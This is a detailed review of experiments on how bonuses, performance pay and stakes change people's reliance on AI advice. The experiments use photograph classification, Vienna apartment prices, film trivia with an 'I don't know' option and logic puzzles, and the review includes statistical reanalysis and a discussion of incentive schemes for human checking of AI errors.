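Not all of these matches were copying. Two people looking at the same clear photograph will give the same answer, and a suggestion can help someone see what a blurred one shows. One participant described taking the bonus "if I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up", which is a sensible way to use advice. But working speed suggests many people took a short cut. Those on the flat bonus can't have spent more than about 14 seconds on each image they chose to solve, compared with the 20 the researchers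 had allowed for.

Choosing "accept" is therefore a poor measure of reliance in this experiment. In the group without a bonus, people who wanted to follow the AI had no reason not to choose it. In the groups offered a bonus, they could follow the AI and still be recorded as deciding independently, so reliance must have fallen less than the number of accepted suggestions did.

### Sixty people counted as thousands

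According to the paper, the 1-point gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus and the 1-point loss from the flat one were both highly significant (*p* < 0.001). These claims don't fit the reported effect sizes. Cohen's *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations, and it is 0.087 for the accuracy gain. The *t*-statistic is the same difference divided by its standard error, and it usually has to be at least about 2 for a result to be significant. With *n* people in each group, *t* is about *d* × √(*n*/2). For 60 people per group, that is 0.087 × 5.5, or about 0.5, but the paper reports 5.04.

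Each group would need about 6,700 independent observations to reach 5.04 with such a small effect, but its participants classified only about 1,500 images in total.

The extra observations appear to come from the weighting described in the appendix. People completed different numbers of images, so the researchers gave more weight to those whose results they considered more precise. Someone who completed *n* images and got a share *a* of them right received a weight of *n* / (*a*(1 − *a*)). For 25 images and 64% accuracy, the weight is about 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, very close to the number of observations implied by the reported *t*.

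Some software treats such weights as counts. The documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics package, warns that its weighted *t*-test assumes the weights add up to the sample size. If they don't, a person with a weight of 109 counts as 109 people with identical results. The paper doesn't name its software, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the numbers well. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of error "inflating the units of analysis", and the fake-review experiment seems to have had a similar problem.

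The table below gives *t* values recalculated from the reported effect sizes, counting each person once. Every row compares a bonus group with the no-bonus group.

| Change | Reported *t* | Approximate *t* with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, flat bonus | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Accuracy, flat bonus | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 5.0 | 0.5 |
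| Acceptance where people were stronger, flat bonus | −13.1 | −1.5 |
| Acceptance where people were stronger, targeted bonus | −20.3 | −2.4 |
| Accuracy where people were stronger, targeted bonus | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The overall fall in acceptance is clearly too large to be due to chance, and so is the higher rate of matching the AI's answer after choosing "solve" (*t* of about 9 for the flat bonus). Both changes in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The reported gain of 1 point from the targeted bonus is compatible with a true effect between a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 5, and a simple comparison would need roughly 2,000 people per group to detect a 1-point gain. Even the 7-point gain on images where people were stronger could be due to chance. The theory predicts a gain on those images, so the result deserves a larger study, or an analysis of individual answers that allows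 for differences between people and between images.

The weights also distort the averages, because they are largest for people whose acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%. Someone who accepted one suggestion in 27 counts seven times as much as someone who accepted half. People who accepted none or all would have had an infinite weight, so the researchers gave them 125% of the largest weight in their group, then capped the most extreme values. In the flat-bonus group, the weighting pulled the average towards people who almost never accepted. The reported average of 13.0% is lower than the rate for any of the three sets of images (29.7%, 15.4% and 17.7%), which could not happen with an ordinary average.

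A plain average of the three sets gives acceptance rates of about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted one. Acceptance then falls by 27 points with the flat bonus and 15 with the targeted one, instead of 37 and 31. These smaller drops are still too large to be due to chance if people varied as much as the reported effect sizes imply. Accuracy averages 64%, 64% and 68%, so the targeted bonus appears about four times as effective as in the headline result, and the flat bonus doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. These figures aren't definitive because the averages for each set are also weighted, but they show that the size of the accuracy gain depends heavily on the method of averaging.

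### Setting the bonus in practice

An employer who wants to pay λ/*q* must know how much effort a task takes and how likely the worker is to get it right. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks. Suppose an employer at +4/−16 offers everyone the 2.2-cent bonus that suits the person in the earlier example. Among workers as accurate as that person, one who values the effort at 1 cent will reject an AI that is right 94% of the time, because their threshold is 0.95, while one who values it at 4 cents will accept an AI that is right 80% of the time.

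Such mistakes have larger effects when the stakes are small. In that example, misjudging effort by a cent moves the threshold by 5 percentage points. In the photograph experiment, where a right answer was worth 3 pence before any bonus, misjudging effort by a penny moves it by 33 points. Under the formula, bonuses must also be largest where independent work is least likely to succeed. If the effort is equivalent to losing 2 cents, someone who is right 20% of the time would need a 10-cent bonus.

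Targeting avoids some of this by paying only where the person's judgement is likely to add something, but it depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated. If the AI is confidently wrong, the person gets no bonus for checking it.

The employer must also be able to tell whether someone worked independently. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that workers on Prolific were paid for 99.6% of the submissions on which they had used AI. Where the instructions explicitly forbade AI, researchers paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision. They may not have noticed the AI use, or may have preferred not to reject anyone's work.

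One solution is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as in the fake-review experiment. This prevents copying, but people then have to work through every case, including those where the AI is much better than they are.

### Paying people to catch errors

Another approach is to reward people for finding the AI's mistakes. Ordinary pay for accuracy does this to some extent, because a person who corrects a wrong suggestion earns the reward for a right answer. But as the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to find, so the reward must be larger to make checking worthwhile. Suppose checking a suggestion takes 2 cents' worth of effort and reveals any error. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reward of 10 cents per correct answer is enough. At a 2% error rate the reward must be $1, and at 0.1% it must be $20. The employer would pay this on almost every task, whether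 or not the check found an error.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation may reasonably respond by doing without human checks, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The problem is smaller when people know the AI's error boundary, or where it is likely to fail, because they can then check only those cases, which also reduces the cost of supervision.

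In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that more elaborate payment rules can't solve the problem if they depend only on how accurate people's answers are. Their proof covers random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and payments for agreeing with other workers. In each case, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The model assumes pay can't fall below zero. Otherwise, a large enough fine for each mistake could keep people checking without raising their average pay, but workers would have to risk losing money.

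Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors. The employer picks a small, random share of tasks whose answers it already knows, shows the worker a deliberately wrong suggestion on each, and pays a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 40 cents, a worker who checks every suggestion earns an average of 2 cents per task in bonuses, however accurate the AI is. Someone who copies every suggestion never receives the bonus, which closes the loophole in the photograph experiment. The employer only needs to know whether the worker caught the error, not whether they worked independently.

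The method works only if people can't recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers in ways that resemble its real mistakes or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Planting errors also changes what people learn about the AI. If an AI is right 98% of the time and 5% of tasks contain a planted error, the suggestions people see are right only about 93% of the time. Workers whose trust matches their experience will underestimate the AI whenever they use it without planted errors. If the planted errors differ in kind from the AI's own, people may also learn to look for failures in the wrong places.

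## Fixed pay, performance pay and tournaments in a price-estimation task

Employers who offer a bonus for independent work want people to rely less on advice. Paying people for accuracy can also reduce their reliance on advice, unintentionally. In two older experiments, it led people to abandon a rule that would have served them better than their own judgement. But a much larger recent experiment found that paying for accuracy made people rely more on advice.

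### Trying to beat the formula

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, showed people the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which had won honours. They also gave some participants a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was difficult to beat. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) report in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* that unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right, while those who could earn 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

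According to Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Arkes and colleagues had simulated the data so that any information outside the formula was random, which meant participants could beat the formula only by luck. Someone who overrides a 70%-accurate formula on a yes-or-no question under these conditions is right 30% of the time. If people override it in a share *d* of cases, their accuracy is therefore 0.70 − 0.40*d*. By this calculation, unpaid participants overrode the formula for about two students in 20 and paid participants for about three and a half. The extra overrides cost each paid participant about 6 cents, so they had little financial reason to stop.

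Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found the same effect when people used a decision aid to predict bonds' credit ratings. Ashton called the result "paradoxical" because people did worse when they had more reason to do well.

The usual explanation is that payment makes people try harder, and in these tasks they do so by adding their own judgement to a rule that works better without it. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments and found that payment tends to improve performance when it increases effort and more effort produces better answers. In one study they describe, people tried to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in a company. Payment raised the number they recalled from 9.8 to 12.0, but raised the number they could recognise in a list only from 15.8 to 16.3. The explanation is less certain for the honours predictions because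 Arkes and colleagues didn't measure effort directly.

Effort alone can't explain the result, because a person who knew that the formula was unbeatable would have followed it at any rate of pay. People must also have overestimated their own ability. Suppose someone believes that studying the grades would raise their accuracy from 70% to 80%, and that this takes 0.6 cents' worth of effort. Without payment, they have no financial reason to study the grades, so they follow the formula. At 10 cents a prediction, they expect studying to earn them an extra 1 cent, so they override the formula and, on average, earn less than if they had followed it.

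### Pricing apartments in Vienna

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens with advice from an AI. They asked 1,489 people, averaging about 25 years old, to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Participants saw a photograph, a description, review scores and a map for each apartment. The study combined three pay schemes with three kinds of advice, making nine groups of 142 to 186 people.

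People on fixed pay earned the same however accurate they were. Performance pay depended on a person's own accuracy, while tournament pay depended on how their accuracy compared with other people's.

Performance pay gives people a reason to use good advice, but a tournament can give them a reason to depart from it, because everyone receives the same advice. Suppose ten people all copy an AI's estimate of €100, and the most accurate person wins a single prize. An eleventh person who copies it has one chance in 11 of winning. If the true price is equally likely to be above or below €100, someone who says €101 instead will win almost half the time. The strength of this temptation depends on the number of rivals and prizes, and on how many people copy the advice.

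One third of participants received no advice, and another third saw an AI's estimate. The AI was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used details such as the district, the number of beds and the average review rating. The remaining third were told that their advice combined this model with the views of five people who knew the Vienna property market.

### Measuring the weight of advice

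Participants who received advice made a first estimate, saw the advice and then made a final estimate. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first estimates €60, sees advice of €100 and changes their estimate to €80, they have moved €20 of a possible €40, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

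The measure can take extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. A person who first estimates €98, sees advice of €100 and then settles on €90 has a weight of −4, although they changed their estimate by only €8. In their main analysis, the researchers therefore limited the weight to between 0 and 1. They also left out the roughly 2% of cases in which the first estimate equalled the advice, because the weight is then undefined.

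The weight measures reliance, and the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²),

where *s* is the typical size of the person's error and *a* is the typical size of the adviser's. Someone who is typically wrong by €30, with an adviser who is typically wrong by €10, should give the advice a weight of 900/1,000, or 0.9. The typical error of their final estimate is then about €9.50. Splitting the difference, which may feel like a fair compromise, would raise it to about €16.

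### How good the advice was

The AI's advice was much better than most people's first estimates. The researchers used regression to predict each apartment's true price from the AI's estimate and the person's first estimate. When the AI's estimate was €1 higher and the person's was the same, the true price was 85 to 88 cents higher on average. When the person's estimate was €1 higher and the AI's was the same, the true price was only 2 to 6 cents higher. So the best combination of the two would have given the AI's estimate about 95% of the weight.

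Participants could see the photographs, which the AI didn't use, yet their first estimates added less to its advice than might have been expected. A few wildly wrong guesses can make such estimates look less useful than they usually are, and someone who knew Vienna well may have been right to give the AI somewhat less weight. For most participants, though, relying more on the advice was the right response, and those who gave it more weight made smaller errors.

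### What performance pay and tournaments changed

Greiner and colleagues found that performance pay and tournaments increased reliance on the advice. The table shows how much higher the weight of advice was in the other groups than among people on fixed pay who saw the plain AI advice.

| Pay and advice | First apartment | Apartments 2–5 | Apartments 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay, AI | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
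| Tournament, AI | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Fixed pay, AI and experts | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Performance pay, AI and experts | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Tournament, AI and experts | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

Performance pay moved someone whose first estimate was €40 away from the advice about €4 closer to it. With plain AI advice, the effect of performance pay was too large to be due to chance at every stage, while the effect of the tournament was clear only after the first apartment. The tournament increased reliance less than performance pay did, which is consistent with some people trying to stand out from their rivals, but after the first apartment this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The analysis treats each person's ten estimates as related, which avoids the exaggerated certainty in the fake-review and photograph experiments.

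People also worked harder: among those who received advice, performance pay added about 7 seconds per apartment and the tournament about 6. Nearly all the extra time went into the first estimate, before people saw the advice. People who had worked harder on their own estimates then moved further towards the AI's. The older explanation suggests that effort displaces advice, which would have made them more reluctant to give up their own estimates.

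Overconfidence didn't reverse the effect either. The researchers classified about two-thirds of the people who received advice as overconfident. With plain AI advice, performance pay raised the weight on the advice by 0.08 among overconfident people and by 0.15 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Despite the increase in reliance, neither performance pay nor the tournament clearly reduced the error in the final estimates of people who received advice. The researchers suspected that large differences between participants were hiding a benefit, so they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone had given the advice the average weight for their group. With this adjustment, performance pay reduced errors significantly, but the tournament still did not. The adjusted improvement was only about a sixteenth of the benefit of having AI advice at all.

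Tournament pay may have helped people who had no advice. It reduced their errors on the second to fifth apartments by about a third as much as AI advice did, but did not clearly reduce them on the others. The researchers' earlier abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that financial incentives improved performance both with and without advice. Their 2024 abstract claims only that people spent more time and relied more on the advice, which fits the detailed results better.

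There is also little sign that pay increased trust. After the task, people who had received advice rated the algorithm's credibility from 0 to 10. With plain AI advice, ratings were 0.2 points higher on performance pay than on fixed pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were 0.4 points higher in the tournament than on fixed pay, which was borderline statistically significant. Pay seems to have changed what people did with the advice more than what they thought of it. This makes sense, because someone on fixed pay can believe an AI is more accurate and still have no financial reason to correct their first estimate.

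### Adding human experts to the description

Describing the advice as partly human had its clearest effect under fixed pay, where it raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.09 on the first apartment and about 0.05 afterwards. The description made almost no difference under performance pay, perhaps because people already had a reason to use the advice. After the first apartment, the differences in this effect between pay schemes could be due to chance.

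The researchers then tested whether the way the experts and the AI work together affects the advice's credibility. They gave each of 1,516 people from an Austrian university one of six descriptions of the advice. In one version, the experts adjusted the AI's prediction, and in another, the AI adjusted theirs. Two others gave the experts either half or a fifth of the weight. Average credibility was between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 10 for every version.

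Only 56% of the people whose description explained how the predictions were combined could identify that explanation afterwards, although the results were much the same among those who could. All six versions also mentioned human experts, so the survey can't show whether including them makes advice more credible than AI alone. Under fixed pay in the main experiment, the description increased reliance on the advice but had no clear effect on its credibility.

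### Why the older result didn't recur

The order of the steps may explain part of the reversal. Greiner and colleagues required everyone to make a first estimate, so using the advice afterwards saved no effort. In the honours task, people could use the formula instead of thinking about the grades, but payment gave them a reason to think. The fake-review experiment also asked people for their own judgement first, and higher stakes slightly increased the use of good advice there too.

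Price estimates also allow compromise. Someone who thinks they know better than the AI can still move halfway towards its estimate and become more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, they must either follow the formula or contradict it, so a little overconfidence can lead to a completely wrong answer. Participants also knew that the formula would be wrong about six students in 20, which may have tempted them to look for the exceptions. Someone who overrides the formula for six students picked at random will, on average, be right about only 58% of all 20.

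The older effect may also never have been very reliable. Camerer and Hogarth warned that many findings of harm from incentives were likely to be controversial and suggested replicating them. Later evidence is mixed. A 2011 experiment by Samuels and Whitecotton again found that payment made people less accurate when they had a decision rule. But Neumann and colleagues, who used real data on people's performance instead of simulated data, found that payment slightly increased use of the rule. They had expected payment to help only people who had watched a video explaining why rules tend to beat intuition, but found no evidence that it had a larger effect on those people.

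The quality of the advice probably matters too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, playing for money made people rely less on an AI that gave wrong answers. Together with the apartment experiment, this suggests that pay for accuracy can move people towards good advice and away from bad. But the two experiments used different tasks, and Greiner and colleagues gave everyone advice from the same accurate model. Their participants may have become better at judging the advice, or just more willing to follow whatever the AI recommended.

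## Wrong AI answers and the option to say "I don't know"

Participants in the apartment experiment had to name a price even if they were unsure. Most experiments on AI advice also require an answer, so a person who believes the AI and a person who has no better idea give the same one. If people can decline to answer, a person with no better idea can say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) added this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* and found that people with access to an AI almost stopped declining, even when the AI was nearly always wrong and mistakes carried a penalty.

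### Six questions about films

The 3,132 participants in the five experiments all answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Little online text describes such details, so language models tend to make up an answer. The researchers chose the model Step 3.5 Flash because it almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers counted both, as well as random typing, as declining to answer.

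In the first experiment, Study 1a, no money depended on the answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three recorded AI answers for each question. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with access to it declined 3%. The later experiments used the same recordings.

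Almost all the recorded answers were wrong, but one of the three about a cartoon turtle said it was green, which is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another recorded answer described the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, and "white" is also on the list. A participant who copied every recorded answer would score about 6%, or 11% if they shortened the uniform answer to "white". In Study 4, where everyone in the AI group saw the advice, people with nothing at stake scored 7%, so most of them probably copied nearly every answer.

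### Ten cents either way

In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants played for money. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so the break-even reliability was 0.50. In Study 2, participants were told the payment rule once, at the start, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Studies 3 and 4 had no confidence ratings and displayed the payment rule beside every question. People in the AI groups chose whether to ask for advice in Studies 2 and 3, but in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

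| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2** (812 people) | | | | |
| Declined | 17.3% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Correct | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Requests for advice, out of 6 | – | – | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| **Study 3** (843 people) | | | | |
| Declined | 31.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
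| Correct | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Requests for advice, out of 6 | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| **Study 4** (853 people) | | | | |
| Declined | 34.5% | 39.3% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| Correct | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

Access to AI reduced how often people declined to answer by between 16 and 33 percentage points. It also reduced the share of correct answers, from an average of 27.5% to 9.2% when nothing was at stake. Many people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. If they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, wrong answers would have replaced "I don't know" and the share of correct answers would not have fallen.

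The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines figures from two studies, which makes the results look tidier than they were. It reports that declining to answer fell from 44% to 3% while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The figures for declining come from the repeat of Study 1, and those for confidence come from Study 2, where declining fell from only 17% to 1%. The researchers suspected that asking people to rate their confidence had encouraged them to guess.

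Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that stakes would make people decline more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The effect of stakes did not differ significantly between the AI and no-AI groups in any of the three studies. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of declining by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. In Study 4, the increases were 5 points without AI and 6 with it, and in Study 2, stakes had no clear effect in either group. The researchers concluded that stakes and access to AI act largely independently.

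That conclusion is a little too firm. In an average of the three studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones, access to AI reduced the effect of stakes by about 2 points, with a 95% interval from a 6-point reduction to a 2-point increase. Without AI, stakes raised the rate of declining by only 5 or 6 points, so AI may still weaken the effect substantially. The answer also depends on whether change is measured in points or as a ratio. In Study 3, stakes multiplied the rate of declining by 1.3 without AI and by 4.6 with it, because so few people with AI had declined in the first place.

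Stakes had a clearer effect on accuracy. They raised the share of correct answers in all three studies when people had AI advice, but only in Study 2 when they didn't. One sentence at the end of the Study 4 results states the reverse, that incentives increase accuracy "specifically when AI advice is unavailable". This must be a mistake, since stakes in that study raised accuracy from 7% to 14% with AI and left it at 27% without AI.

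People playing for money asked for advice less often, but that explains only part of the improvement. If people in Study 3 had done as well as the group without AI on the questions they didn't ask about, asking less often would have raised accuracy by about 2.4 points. It rose by 5.5. In Study 4, where everyone was shown the advice, accuracy rose by 7 points. People with money at stake must also have rejected more of the advice they saw, or skipped it mainly when they knew the answer. Some may have looked up answers, but the researchers didn't record whether they did.

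### What the answers earned

The paper doesn't report earnings, but they can be calculated from the published rates. Every answer that was neither correct nor declined was wrong, so average earnings per question are the share right minus the share wrong, multiplied by 10 cents.

| With stakes | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Earnings per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 33.4% | 45.5% | 21.1% | −1.21 |
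| Study 2, AI | 17.3% | 80.9% | 1.8% | −6.36 |
| Study 3, no AI | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% | −0.55 |
| Study 3, AI | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% | −6.02 |
| Study 4, no AI | 27.1% | 33.6% | 39.3% | −0.65 |
| Study 4, AI | 14.3% | 78.6% | 7.1% | −6.43 |

People in all six groups lost money on average, whereas someone who declined every question would have broken even. People without AI came close to breaking even. In Study 3, they lost about half a cent a question because 45% of the answers they chose to give were right, slightly below the rate needed to avoid a loss. People with AI lost about 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over the whole task, because only 17% of the answers they gave were right.

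Access to AI therefore cost people in Study 3 about 5.5 cents a question. Around 3.3 cents came from wrong answers replacing "I don't know", which cost 10 cents each. The other 2.2 cents came from wrong answers replacing right ones. These were rarer but cost 20 cents each, because the person lost 10 cents instead of gaining 10. An experiment without the option to decline would have shown the loss of correct answers but not the larger loss from answering wrongly instead of saying "I don't know".

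By the same arithmetic, the groups without stakes in Study 3 would have lost 7.7 cents a question with AI and 1.3 cents without it if they had played for the same money and behaved no differently. Stakes therefore saved people 1.7 cents a question with AI and 0.7 cents without it.

The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers took losses out of the base pay or paid no bonus to anyone who finished below zero, so it isn't clear that anyone actually lost money. The base pay was £0.30, roughly 40 US cents, and six wrong answers would cost 60 cents. Someone with a 38% chance of being right on each question would lose an average of 14 cents by answering all six if losses were real, but would gain about 4 cents if the total could never fall below zero. Participants who suspected that a small online study wouldn't take their pay away had little reason to say "I don't know".

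### Why people stopped declining

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But how often people decline to answer also depends on how likely they think they are to be right, and their confidence changed greatly in Study 2.

If the ratings are treated as probabilities, the average participant with AI and money at stake gave themselves a 73.5% chance of being right. At +10/−10, that person would expect to earn 4.7 cents by answering. The average participant without AI gave themselves a 37.7% chance and would expect to lose 2.5 cents, yet that group answered 79% of the questions. Judged by their own estimates, people without AI answered too readily. People with AI were badly mistaken about the advice, but given what they believed, they mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

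These are averages, and individual ratings could show a different pattern. The direct test would compare equally confident people with and without AI to see whether those with AI declined to answer less often. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet say whether people trusted the AI, felt that having an answer available made it easier to commit to one, or never stopped to consider whether they knew.

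A different payoff table would also help. If a correct answer earned 4 cents and a wrong one lost 16, someone who was 73.5% confident would lose an average of 1.3 cents by answering and should decline. If people with AI still answered nearly everything at those payoffs, a mistaken belief of this size could no longer explain their behavior.

The experiments also provide little evidence about learning, because the paper describes no feedback on answers. Participants could recognise an AI mistake only if they already knew the answer. Their behaviour shows how people respond to payoffs given their existing beliefs about AI, and the 10-cent stakes gave them no new information about this AI.

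Even with feedback, six questions at +10/−10 would give users little chance to learn. The user in the hot stove example would stop following the AI only after five wrong answers in a row, with one question left.

### Right and wrong advice on logic puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an AI that was right about half the time, and in one experiment they told people whether their answers were correct. They coined "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrasted it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand a specific job to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep control of the reasoning.

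Participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short and confident explanation.

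In Study 1, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Average confidence was 77% for people with access to the chatbot and 65% for people working alone.

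The 80% figure overstates how much thinking people gave up, because many would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer on their own. Accuracy fell by 14 points when the chatbot was wrong. If only people who consulted it were affected, and they were as good at the puzzles as everyone else, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. On those assumptions, only about a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced a right one. The final answer also doesn't show whether someone accepted the chatbot's reasoning without thinking or checked it and made the same mistake.

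Across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people with access to it solved an average of 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people's reactions to its right and wrong answers didn't depend on how reliable it was overall, access would have improved accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

Study 3 tested whether people would scrutinise the chatbot's advice more if they had a reason to. Of the 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group received neither payments nor feedback. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so an option to say "I don't know" would have been useless. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

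| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, among people who asked | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice accepted, among people who asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzle solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected wrong advice more than twice as often, but they still accepted well over half of it. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. Payments make it more worthwhile to check an answer. Feedback can do the same by showing people that the chatbot is often wrong, but only the response to feedback would be learning.

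General distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people who got the bonus and feedback also accepted more of the right advice. They seem to have worked harder on the puzzles. Without the chatbot, they solved 64% of puzzles, compared with 42% for the other group. With it, the gap was smaller, at 63% to 50%. Someone who can solve a puzzle can also recognise a wrong answer to it, so people may have become better at logic puzzles, at least during the task, without becoming better judges of AI. They also got no overall benefit from the chatbot, whereas the other group solved more puzzles with it than without it.

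Comparing the two groups on the first puzzle alone would help isolate the effect of the money, because nobody had received feedback yet. Giving some people only the bonus and others only the feedback would separate the two effects more cleanly. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, used this kind of design with 704 people who practised fractions with an AI assistant. The reward was 10 points for a correct answer reached with no help or only general guidance, 5 if the person had used an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The feedback described how much help a person had requested and what that meant for their skills.

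Feedback roughly halved the odds that people requested a complete answer, and it improved their scores on a later test without AI. The researchers found no evidence that the reward changed either outcome. Their study addressed lost practice rather than bad advice, and the feedback was about people's habits rather than whether answers were right. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute the whole effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment to money. Another reason is Jones and colleagues' finding that a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people far less often when they learned the right answers.

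### Deliberately bad advice and usually reliable AI

One objection to both sets of experiments is that the researchers rigged the advice. People who use AI every day may have found it right most of the time, which would make following it sensible. If an AI is right 90% of the time, and each right answer earns 10 cents while each wrong one loses 10 cents, copying all its answers earns an average of 8 cents a question. If an experimenter secretly supplies a much worse AI, people who follow it can lose money, but this doesn't show that following it was a mistake given what they knew.

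The choice of film questions adds to the problem. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the other questions correctly. Participants used to models like these had some reason to expect good answers.

The researchers reply that they chose bad advice deliberately. When advice is good, relying on it is usually rational, so a fall in independent judgement could simply be an efficient division of labour. They argue that using a model that was almost always wrong rules out the explanation that people were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. This argument works only in hindsight, because nobody told participants how reliable the model was. The researchers accept that their results don't measure the accuracy of AI assistants in general, and that nobody has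 tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

The objection applies less to Shaw and Nave because their chatbot also gave right answers. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the AI is statistically superior. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw said that researchers need to randomise whether the AI is right to observe the effect at all. Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI, and said the next step was to study medicine, law and education. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave said the goal was to help people benefit when the AI is correct without losing when it is wrong. By that standard, the important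 figure from their first study is the small gap, 13 points, between how often people followed right and wrong advice.

The lack of feedback in the film experiments also partly answers the objection. Participants had little way of knowing that this AI was unusually bad, so they probably reacted to each wrong answer much as they would to an occasional, equally plausible error by a better AI. The experiments are therefore more informative about how people respond to an AI's mistakes than about how much those mistakes harm them overall, which depends on how often the AI is wrong.

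*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an older experiment on spotting lies, supports the view that people's expectations cause much of the harm from poor AI advice. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was telling the truth. When they got advice from a poor AI without knowing its quality, they did worse than they could have done alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers told them how good the AI was. A good AI helped whether or not people knew its quality.

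Testing the option to say "I don't know" with a reliable AI would require a different measure. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the scoring is +10/−10, people should hardly ever decline unless they can tell which answers are wrong, so a low rate of declining would no longer indicate a problem. Researchers would have to check whether people decline more often when the AI is wrong.

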